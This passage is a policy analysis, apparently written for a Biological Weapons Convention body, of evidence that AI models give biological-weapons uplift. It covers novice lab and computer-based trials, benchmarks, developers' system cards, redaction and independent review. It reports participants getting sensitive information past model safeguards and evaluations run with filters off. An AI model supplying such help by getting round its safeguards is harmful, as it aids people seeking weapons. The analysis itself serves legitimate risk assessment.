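The 41 per cent is best read as an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledged. People who chose correctly may have been more careful, and so better at the bench too. The recount also covers only people who had AI. Showing whether bad advice left them worse off than they would have been without AI would require the same count for the internet group, in which 14 of 76 people completed the task.

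But other evidence from the trial supports the explanation. Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first request sooner than the others but were no quicker to make a correct one. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

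These mistakes directly affected the main result, because nobody could complete the core sequence without assembling the DNA. At most 12 people in the AI group could therefore have succeeded, however well they did everything else. If all 60 people who asked for materials had started with a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32 per cent) would have completed the task, compared with 18 per cent in the internet group. The calculation is rough and probably generous, but it shows how much could depend on a single kind of error.

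### How much hands-on skill matters

More than three-quarters of the internet group learned to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, and more than half grew cells. If tacit knowledge were the decisive barrier, untrained people working without a teacher should have failed at these tasks, which were the most manual. Hong and colleagues described the cell-growth rate as much higher than they had anticipated, although it is very close to the 53 per cent they had assumed when planning the trial.

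Results like these fit the argument of Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an opinion piece by SecureBio scientists. They argue that tacit knowledge should not be treated as a single thing, because people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks but need years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They conclude that laboratory inexperience is weak protection against misuse, because the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

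The trial does not fully support this. After eight weeks in a laboratory equipped for them, about 94 per cent of participants had not completed the core sequence. Even among the 29 people with AI who had a workable plan for assembling DNA, 17 failed. Some may have run out of time, and a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, but the bench work was still clearly difficult.

The successes also seem to have gone to the same few people. Participants could attempt the virus task only after succeeding with cells, so completing the core sequence meant succeeding at both the DNA task and the virus task. If success at these two tasks had been unrelated, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did with AI and five without. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that ability or persistence carried over from one task to the next, which fits what Mouton and colleagues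 found about the make-up of teams.

Text may be a poor way to teach manual work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Would the result hold for later models?

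The answer depends on why participants failed. Better advice would greatly help someone who competently carries out the wrong plan, but would do little for someone who contaminates every sample. Participants in the trial failed in both ways, and AI developers have been quickly reducing the failures that come from wrong plans.

Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found in the transcripts, and that the older models handled badly worded questions much worse. Both points matter for novices, who often don't know what to ask and can't recognise a wrong answer. The researchers expected that trials with newer models could find more uplift. This is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current systems, but it is still a prediction, because better advice does not guarantee success in the lab.

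Current models also still have limits in laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents from five developers the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them to choose the next step without human help. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. These results bear only loosely on novices, because choosing the next experiment in original research is much harder than picking the right materials for a routine procedure, and because one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed.

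As of early November 2026, no laboratory trial using 2026 models appears to have been published, nor has any comparable trial with trained biologists. In his METR article, Righetti called for researchers to start piloting trials with experts, but he expected these to be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit than novices and success is harder to define when the work is new. He also proposed a large trial about every six months. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was under way, so the results of any single trial will apply to models that developers have already replaced.

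The Active Site trial cost 1.9 million dollars, but Righetti thought finding skilled staff was a bigger obstacle than finding money. Repeating the trial with current models would be especially useful because a comparison group already exists for the same tasks, but the new trial would have to be larger. If better advice really raised success at assembling DNA from 18 to 32 per cent, researchers would need about 150 people in each group, twice as many as in 2025, for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result.

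## Computer-based tests and trials

Computer-based tests are much quicker than laboratory trials. In April 2026, SecureBio had access to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for about a week and ran it through four sets of difficult biology questions and several longer tasks. Researchers can also measure uplift directly by giving the same questions to people with and without AI.

### The trial by Zhang and colleagues

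In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured LLM uplift among 57 novices using eight tests ("in silico" means on a computer). Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers.

Ten of the novices, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. Each typically did one long task, and the researchers randomly assigned who had AI.

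| Test | Subject | Tasks | Time limit per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | General research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
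| World Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | 20 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Programming for biology | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in several parts | 1 | 13 hours |

(LAB-Bench is unrelated to the similarly named LabBench, the 2026 test built on real drug-discovery decisions.)

People in the AI condition could use several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These models are from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial. People in the control condition could use the internet, with AI search summaries switched off.

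Novices with AI did better than the controls on seven of the eight tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7 per cent and the controls scored 5.1 per cent. On the exception, Long-Form Virology, the controls scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce. Everyone taking that test had received the most relevant scientific paper beforehand. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this removed much of AI's advantage, since nobody had to search for the key information. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the size of the uplift depends heavily on the information the control group already has.

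The trial's main weakness is that all the written and multiple-choice results, which cover six of the eight tests, come from ten people. They worked through 206 different questions, which gives a good picture of how much AI helped them, but ten people are a small sample for claims about novices in general. The researchers also could not rule out that some controls secretly used AI, which would have made the measured uplift too small, although hourly pay without bonuses gave the controls little reason to cheat.

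According to the paper's abstract, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This claim needs more caution, because the figure is the share of participants who had made no complaints about safeguards in their written notes, which an AI model searched. Some of them may have met refusals and not thought them worth mentioning.

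### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Pooling all the tests, Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which is not quite the same as a ratio of accuracies. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds = p / (1 − p)

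After adjustment, the controls were right about 5 per cent of the time, so their odds were 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18 per cent. Zhang and colleagues gave the adjusted accuracy with AI as "over 17%". Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as the controls, not four times. If the controls' true accuracy is 5 per cent, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12 and 27 per cent.

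The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies here only because the accuracies are low. If the controls had been right 50 per cent of the time, the same odds ratio would mean a rise to 81 per cent, only 1.6 times the controls' accuracy.

Ratios of any kind also become unstable when the control group scores near zero. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, the AI group gets eight right and the controls get one. The AI group is eight times as accurate. If the controls had guessed one more answer correctly, the ratio would be four, and with two more it would be below three, even though the AI group's score is the same and the gap has only narrowed from seven questions to five. If the controls get nothing right, the ratio is undefined. On one of the programming tasks, neither group scored at all, so no ratio could be calculated.

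The scoring rule can push the controls' scores towards zero. Each question on the Virology Capabilities Test has four to ten statements, and a participant gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing on a question with five statements succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, so the controls' 5.1 per cent was barely better than guessing.

As a rough illustration, assume that every question has five statements and that a person is equally likely to judge each one correctly. A score of 5.1 per cent then means judging about 55 per cent of the statements correctly, and a score of 27.7 per cent means judging about 77 per cent correctly. The score rises more than fivefold, while accuracy on individual statements rises by only two-fifths. The rise in score is more relevant if one mistake ruins an experiment, and the rise in accuracy is more relevant if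 people can notice their mistakes and try again.

This does not fully account for the uplift, because Zhang and colleagues also measured how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer, and novices with AI came closer at every checkpoint. But the size of the multiple depends on choices the test's designers made.

High baselines cause the opposite problem. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that Anthropic set a threshold of fivefold uplift for a trial in which the internet-only score was 25 per cent. Meeting that threshold would take a score of 125 per cent, which is impossible if scores cannot exceed 100 per cent.

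### Novices, experts and models on the same questions

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the tests, and novices with AI outscored the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7 per cent against the experts' 22.2 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41.3 against 31.0 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5 per cent against the novices' 25.3.

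The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The results show that, on questions of this kind, a novice with AI and plenty of time can match a specialist who has neither. They do not show that AI closes the gap between novices and specialists, since specialists can use it too.

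The models often did better with no human involved. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, nearly twice the score of novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5 per cent and novices using AI scored 42.2 per cent. Part of this gap may come from comparing novices with the best model, which a novice can't identify in advance. But the novices also seem to have made poor use of good advice. Most tried to check the models' answers, about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

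Humanity's Last Exam seemed to show the opposite, with novices using AI scoring 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scoring 21.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, a few participants had found questions from this exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. With only 18 questions, a few leaked answers could account for the difference.

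Deferring to the model is a good strategy on a multiple-choice test, where a wrong answer costs one mark. It would be riskier at a laboratory bench. When novices with AI declared themselves completely confident, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. (Controls who were completely confident were right about 35 per cent of the time.)

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Testing a model alone is much cheaper than recruiting novices, so most computer-based evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed scoring method. The most prominent one in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. The designers left out overtly hazardous material and tried to write questions whose answers people could not find online.

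Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of them. A year later, SecureBio's staff tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent, the highest of any model they had tested and higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored all the experts. The experts usually answered only some of the questions, so these comparisons are not exact, but the gap between 22 and 52 per cent is too wide for that to matter much.

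The experts' low average partly reflects the strict scoring. Under the same rough assumption of five statements per question, a virologist who judges 74 per cent of the statements correctly scores 22 per cent. Specialists may also sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the official answer.

Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, because a model that declines to answer a question about a dangerous pathogen may be able to answer it correctly. SecureBio therefore also calculates scores from only the questions a model answered, but a model may refuse the questions that would have been hardest. Claude Opus 4 outscored GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test by this method, after refusing more than 90 per cent of the questions. GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested with OpenAI's content filter switched off, refused almost none of them and scored 64.7 per cent.

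An advisory body should also note that much of this evidence comes from one organisation. SecureBio produced at least five of the eight tests in the novice trial, several of its staff helped run that trial, and its scientists contributed to the reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts. As a sensible safeguard, the researchers who collected the novice data could not see most of the correct answers. But these studies are not fully independent, and a mistake in how SecureBio writes or marks questions could affect several of them at once.

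### Do the tests still separate models?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Many biology benchmarks are now saturated. In 2025, Sunishchal Dev and colleagues at RAND compared many models on a range of biology knowledge tests and found that the leading ones matched or exceeded experts. In June 2025, Ho and Berg collected results from RAND and others. They found that models had mostly been below expert level in early 2023 and that nearly all the public multiple-choice tests had since become saturated. The Virology Capabilities Test was the main exception.

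The top score on the test was 52 per cent in April 2026, and the top scores on its three companion tests from SecureBio were roughly 55 to 65 per cent among models that answered most of the questions. These scores leave room for improvement, so the tests can still rank models. They are no longer useful for checking whether models have reached expert level, because models have now done so on all four. Developers have released stronger models since April, so the scores have probably risen again.

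A RAND team that included Dev looked at this question by question. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version of the method, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

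where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. Take two models with abilities of 3 and 5. On an easy question with a difficulty of 0, they answer correctly 95 and 99 per cent of the time, so the question says almost nothing about which is better. On a question with a difficulty of 4, they succeed 27 and 73 per cent of the time. A benchmark full of easy questions can therefore make two very different models look the same.

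Ellison and colleagues found that many existing questions were no longer informative, but that a set of difficult ones still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are theoretically relevant to real-world risk. The BWC's experts should therefore be careful in interpreting a flat average, because a model that improves from 93 to 95 per cent on an old benchmark may have made most of its progress on the few questions relevant to that risk.

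### Knowledge and completed work

Ho and Berg argued that these tests are more informative when models do badly. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be much help to someone doing it, whereas a high score is ambiguous. Their argument is mostly right, but a low score is reassuring only if the researchers tried hard to get good answers and the model was not refusing. Writing about safety assessments in general, Brent and McKelvey warned that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

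High scores are ambiguous partly because a written question describes the experiment, includes the relevant details and lists the possible explanations. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it accurately before a model can help. Some benchmarks are even further from real work. One part of LAB-Bench asks models to find errors that its designers inserted into published procedures, but as Ho and Berg noted, a real person could use the correct published version.

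In the RAND study *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried a more realistic format. They asked a model to write out the steps of common laboratory procedures and found that it could provide relevant instructions. Software graded the answers, and the researchers acknowledged that its accuracy needed more rigorous study. Open-ended answers are closer to what a user would want from a model, but they are much harder to mark than multiple-choice ones.

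No question-and-answer test measures manual skill or access to equipment. Ho and Berg thought that strong results on questions about practical problem-solving should still shift the views of people who regard tacit knowledge as a major barrier. That seems fair, because chatbots can evidently now provide some of what scientists used to learn only from colleagues.

The scores are therefore good evidence that current models can supply specialist knowledge, and the novice trial is reasonable evidence that untrained people can obtain some of that knowledge from them. Neither shows how likely a person is to finish a piece of laboratory work. Estimating that from a test score would require data on how laboratory success rises with scores. The Active Site trial provides only one rough data point, because it covered one generation of models and recorded a handful of successes.

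## Evaluations by the AI developers themselves

AI developers can produce evidence that outsiders cannot easily get. They can test a model before release and with its safeguards switched off, and they can monitor how customers use it after release. They also profit from selling it, and they largely decide for themselves whether a worrying result should delay a release. Anthropic appears to have published more human uplift trials of its own models than any other developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven companies, listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

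### Anthropic's trials, 2025 to 2026

The trial on that list tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Contractors in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the second group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Claude averaged 63 per cent, about two and a half times as high.

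Anthropic had set fivefold uplift as its threshold for significant additional risk, which, as Ho and Berg noticed, nobody could reach from a baseline of 25 per cent. The trial found only half that uplift. Anthropic nevertheless released Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), explaining that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its best model would help people with basic STEM backgrounds who tried to develop such weapons. The numerical threshold therefore seems to have had little influence on the decision. The trial could also reliably detect only large effects. By the formula used earlier for OpenAI's study, a trial with nine people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 1.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

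In November 2025, Anthropic changed both the participants and the question for Claude Opus 4.5. The system card, the developer's published account of how it tested the model, includes an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial". ASL-4 was the next level in the company's policy, and for biology it concerned substantial help to a state programme with moderate resources and its own expert teams. Biologists with PhD-level training wrote protocols for a demanding virology task. Those using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, but their protocols still contained errors that would have made them fail.

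The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that 33 biologists with PhD-level training scored 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the card, reports that the participants had no weapons expertise. It also reports that in a trial built around a catastrophic scenario, nobody wrote a plan that the expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable.

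| Model | Participants | Result against internet only | Ratio | Threshold in question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Contractors, 8–10 per group | 63% against 25% | 2.5 | Help to people with basic technical training |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | PhD-level biologists | Not comparable in marks | 1.97 | Help to a state programme |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 33 PhD-level biologists | 64% against 37% | 1.7 | Novel weapons |

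The ratios fell as the models improved, probably because the control groups did better rather than because AI became less useful. Trained biologists with a search engine can already do part of the work, and the highest possible ratio falls from 4 when the controls score 25 per cent to 2.7 when they score 37. The participants, tasks and marking schemes also changed, so the three ratios do not establish a trend in AI's usefulness in either direction.

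The choice of scale can determine whether a result exceeds its threshold. Converting the Opus 4 scores to odds, as Zhang and colleagues did with their test results, gives a ratio of (0.63/0.37) ÷ (0.25/0.75), or about 5.1, just above fivefold. Odds are an awkward way to describe scores on a plan, and nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its scale to get a lower number. But a threshold stated as a multiple means little unless the company also specifies the scale and the baseline.

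All three trials were planning studies, and the later two measured individual biologists against a threshold about state programmes or novel weapons. The Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview results are good evidence that trained people write better plans with these models, but the trials did not test laboratory work.

### The thresholds for known and novel weapons

In 2026, Anthropic began using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create, obtain and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and better-resourced groups.

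Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *Claude Fable 5*, treated the models as having CB-1 capabilities. It placed them below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. That statement is hard to reconcile with a rating below CB-2 because, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the CB-2 threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors.

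Anthropic has since reworded the threshold. Its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, one of a series on the catastrophic risks from all its models, applies the threshold to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepted in the report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but concluded that they do not meet the new definition.

The new wording has some merit, because it is easier to test whether a model can replace a specialist than whether its help is "significant", but it is also narrower. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called substitution a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that path. He also expected any leading developer to adjust its thresholds if a model crossed one in a way that seemed harmless. An advisory body that compared "CB-2 not crossed" in June with the same finding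 in August would be comparing results based on two different definitions of the threshold.

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, too, reaches the level for known chemical and biological weapons but not the level for novel ones (CB-2). It also judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that this is probably right but found the evidence thin. Anthropic's case rested mostly on specialists who probed the model and judged its ideas poor. There may have been fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

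The reviewers also doubted one of the automated tests. Human participants had two to three hours for the task, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, but their figures of 50 dollars for the tokens and 150 to 250 dollars an hour for a scientist imply a ratio of about 6 to 15. Cost is only a rough measure of effort, but a serious attacker would not stop at 50 dollars, so a test with that limit may make a model look weaker than it is.

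Anthropic classifies some models by comparing them with models it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier, and the July card for Opus 5 argued that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. This is a sensible way to save effort, but an error in assessing the stronger model carries over to every model compared with it.

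### OpenAI's "High" classification

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology, the first time it had applied that label. Under the company's framework, a system has High capability if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system met this definition and described the classification as a precaution.

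OpenAI based the classification on computer-based tests of the model and attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from it. There was no new trial comparing people with and without AI. The classification therefore means that OpenAI could not rule out uplift. It does not measure uplift, so it does not contradict the Active Site trial.

The definition in OpenAI's framework also uses an unusual baseline, the tools available in 2021. The trials described so far use the internet as it was when they took place. Search engines, free chatbots and online video have all improved since 2021, so a model could meet OpenAI's definition and still add little to what people can find today. The 2021 baseline makes sense for a company that wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, but it would be nearly impossible to recreate in a trial.

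AI developers rely heavily on benchmarks. In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up around 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. They considered benchmarks the only kind of evaluation whose published results outsiders could clearly interpret, because developers described the other kinds too briefly.

### Why a developer might understate or overstate the risk

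The more familiar suspicion is that developers understate uplift. A high classification can delay a release, add costly safeguards and annoy customers. A developer can get a low result without falsifying anything, by recruiting few participants, giving the model little time, or testing a version that refuses many of the questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for these tests proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), notes that reports sometimes cover only models with safeguards already applied, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone broke the safeguards. It also cites the tobacco industry, Volkswagen's emissions tests and Merck's painkiller Vioxx as cases in which companies presented slanted safety evidence.

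Selective publication is harder to detect. If a developer ran two identical trials and published only the less alarming one, the published estimate would on average be about 0.56 standard errors too low, even if it ran both trials honestly. With nine people per group, that is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this, but there is no outside register of their trials that would show it.

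Honest mistakes may matter more than bad faith when developers evaluate their own models. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low. According to The Next Web, the company later found that its filters for dangerous biological requests had not been running from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate them. Around 50,000 people had access. Anthropic checked the conversations, found no clearly concerning misuse, and changed its rating for February from very low to low. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this itself, but nobody outside the company could have discovered the mistake from the February report.

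Developers also have reasons to overstate the risk. Calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may impress investors and recruits. Alarming findings can support regulation that large companies can afford but small competitors cannot. A company may also exaggerate to protect itself, since underestimating a catastrophic risk would damage it far more than being too cautious.

However, raising alarm can hurt a developer. The critic cremieux argued in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* that Anthropic was partly to blame for a US export-control directive that led to Fable 5 being taken offline, citing an essay in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Stricter filters also drive away biologists with legitimate questions. An alarming statement is somewhat more believable because it usually hurts the company that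 makes it.

The BWC's experts could start by identifying the decision that depended on each claim. A finding of "threshold not crossed" deserves the closest scrutiny when the company needed it to release a model. A precautionary classification is credible evidence that the company was uncertain, but it gives little evidence of the size of the uplift.

### What redaction hides

Developers have a good reason to withhold parts of these studies, since a full description of a realistic weapons task could help someone make a weapon. But they also give other reasons. The published version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) omits information that could help threat actors, proprietary company information, and preliminary analyses that the company was still refining. Omitting the first protects the public, while omitting the other two mainly serves the company. When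 something is missing, readers usually cannot tell which kind of material it was.

Reports of uplift trials often omit the details an assessor most needs. If the task is secret, outsiders cannot judge whether it resembles a real obstacle. Without the marking scheme, they cannot tell whether an extra 27 points means a nearly workable plan or a longer list of correct facts. Under the STREAM standard, developers should publish the number of graders and how well they agreed, the exact model version, the safeguards in force during the test and the result that would have changed the conclusion. Most of this would be safe to publish. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in their report. They wrote the standard for benchmarks, but nearly all of it applies to trials.

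Developers can also redact information unrelated to weapons instructions. For the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used its own model Mythos 5 to check the draft against internal documents. The model's published output included the criticism that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when it could have included a more abstract account. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without changing it.

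A body that assessed only what companies disclose might penalise the most open ones, because their weaknesses are visible. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared how companies described their protections against misuse. It credited OpenAI and especially Anthropic with a reasonable outline, but found almost no information in Google DeepMind's report. Missing information should lower an assessor's confidence at least as much as a disclosed flaw.

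### SecureBio's review of the unredacted report

One remedy is to let an outside reviewer read all the unpublished material. SecureBio did this with the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer, Andrew Liu, worked from the unredacted text. *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, in Homeland Security News Wire, reports that SecureBio described the review as the first of its kind. Critics of the Mythos 5.1 judgement cite SecureBio's review as the pattern for every major release. They want an assessor to see all the non-public data behind a judgement, get answers to follow-up questions and publish conclusions.

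Outside reviewers with this kind of access sometimes disagree with the developer. METR (2026), which also had non-public material, examined another section of the same report, on the risk from AI automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low.

The main limit of such a review is its scope. SecureBio assessed the section that Anthropic had written. The February report did not consider the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, so even a perfect reading of the unredacted text would not have revealed that filters were switched off there. An auditor who could inspect systems and interview staff might have found this.

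SecureBio's independence is partial too. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the organisation licenses its evaluations to several leading AI developers, assesses models for them before release and supplies material for filtering their training data. It also has government contracts and a multi-year philanthropic grant. These ties are a large part of why its staff can judge a system card so well. They also give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and perhaps a reason to see biological risk from AI as important, since that is its field. The second reason pushes towards alarm, so the ties do not all bias a review in the same direction.

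Outside review also still depends on the company. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an external review of a Risk Report. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust did not request a review of the August report. Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers, but it has disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

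### The glyphosate disagreement of 2015

International bodies have dealt with company data before, and their rules differ. In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans.

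IARC normally considers only openly available studies. EFSA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers must submit when they seek approval for a pesticide, which gave it a larger set of long-term animal experiments. IARC's experts knew about many of the industry experiments from a review article, but decided that its summary gave too little detail to evaluate them. Experts would probably set aside a system card too, even though it is public, because an outsider could not check a trial from two pages of description.

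The rules on evidence explain only part of the disagreement. IARC assessed glyphosate both on its own and in the commercial products that people spray, while EFSA assessed the active ingredient and left the products to national regulators. Some of the evidence of DNA damage came from the products, which contain other chemicals. The two bodies also read some of the same rodent studies differently, partly because they favoured different statistical tests. EFSA's conclusion about cancer, like IARC's, was about hazard (whether a substance can cause cancer at all), so the popular explanation that IARC looked at hazard and EFSA at risk (how likely cancer is at real levels of exposure) is incomplete.

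Each rule had a drawback that became clear later. The Agricultural Health Study, a large, publicly funded American study of people who use pesticides, had newer data that showed no clear link between glyphosate and the cancer that most concerned IARC. The researchers did not publish these good data until 2017, so IARC could not use them under a rule meant to keep out hidden industry data.

People distrusted EFSA's conclusion because independent scientists could not check the studies behind it, and EFSA refused requests to release the most important parts. In 2019 the General Court of the European Union annulled those refusals. The same year the EU adopted a law, in force since 2021, that requires companies to notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application and requires EFSA to publish the studies it receives. Advance notification makes it much harder for a company to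 hide an unfavourable result, but no comparable system exists for AI developers.

### Three options for company data

The BWC body could exclude company evidence, discount it, or accept it on condition that somebody independent has reviewed it.

Excluding evidence from companies would be simple and would protect the body from the charge of relying on industry, but the category would be hard to define. Industry helped fund the Active Site trial, and OpenAI published its 2024 study in far more detail than most system cards contain. A more precise rule would exclude evidence that is not openly published, as IARC does. Applied strictly, though, IARC's preference for the published scientific literature would also exclude many independent uplift studies, which appear first as preprints.

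If the body excluded developers' evaluations, it would also lose most of what is known about trained people. The trials of PhD-level biologists with the latest models come from developers, as does nearly all the information about what users attempt. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity that it had identified in 30 days of use. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes the company's claim that providers have a view of real-world use "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". That claim is correct about who holds the data, although the company could not be sure that any of these users intended harm.

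Discounting every developer's estimate towards zero would correct exaggeration but make understatement worse. A pesticide regulator knows which way to adjust a manufacturer's study because the manufacturer nearly always benefits from a finding of "safe". An AI developer may have reasons to overstate or understate uplift. The body would do better to keep the estimate as reported and lower its confidence in it.

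Accepting reviewed evidence is the best of the three, provided the review is thorough. For an uplift trial, the reviewer would need the full task and marking scheme, the individual scores, and a list of every similar trial the company has run, including unpublished ones. The developer should not be able to edit the reviewer's conclusions. If a review met only some of these conditions, the body could still use the study but mark it as partly checked.

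Unlike EFSA, the BWC could not simply obtain the unredacted studies, because the details of a realistic weapons task should not circulate in a Review Group that might have 189 members. Someone else would have to read the sensitive parts and vouch for them. The obvious candidates are the government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, but some delegations would not trust an institute that answers to a rival government. Having two reviewers from different regions make separate public statements would be slower and more expensive, but their conclusions would be much harder to dismiss.

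### The conflict-of-interest rule

The draft's duty to disclose conflicts of interest applies only to people, so it would not cover a company's interest in a study that reaches the committee as evidence. The body would need a separate rule on how it treats sources, and the states could let the body write that rule.

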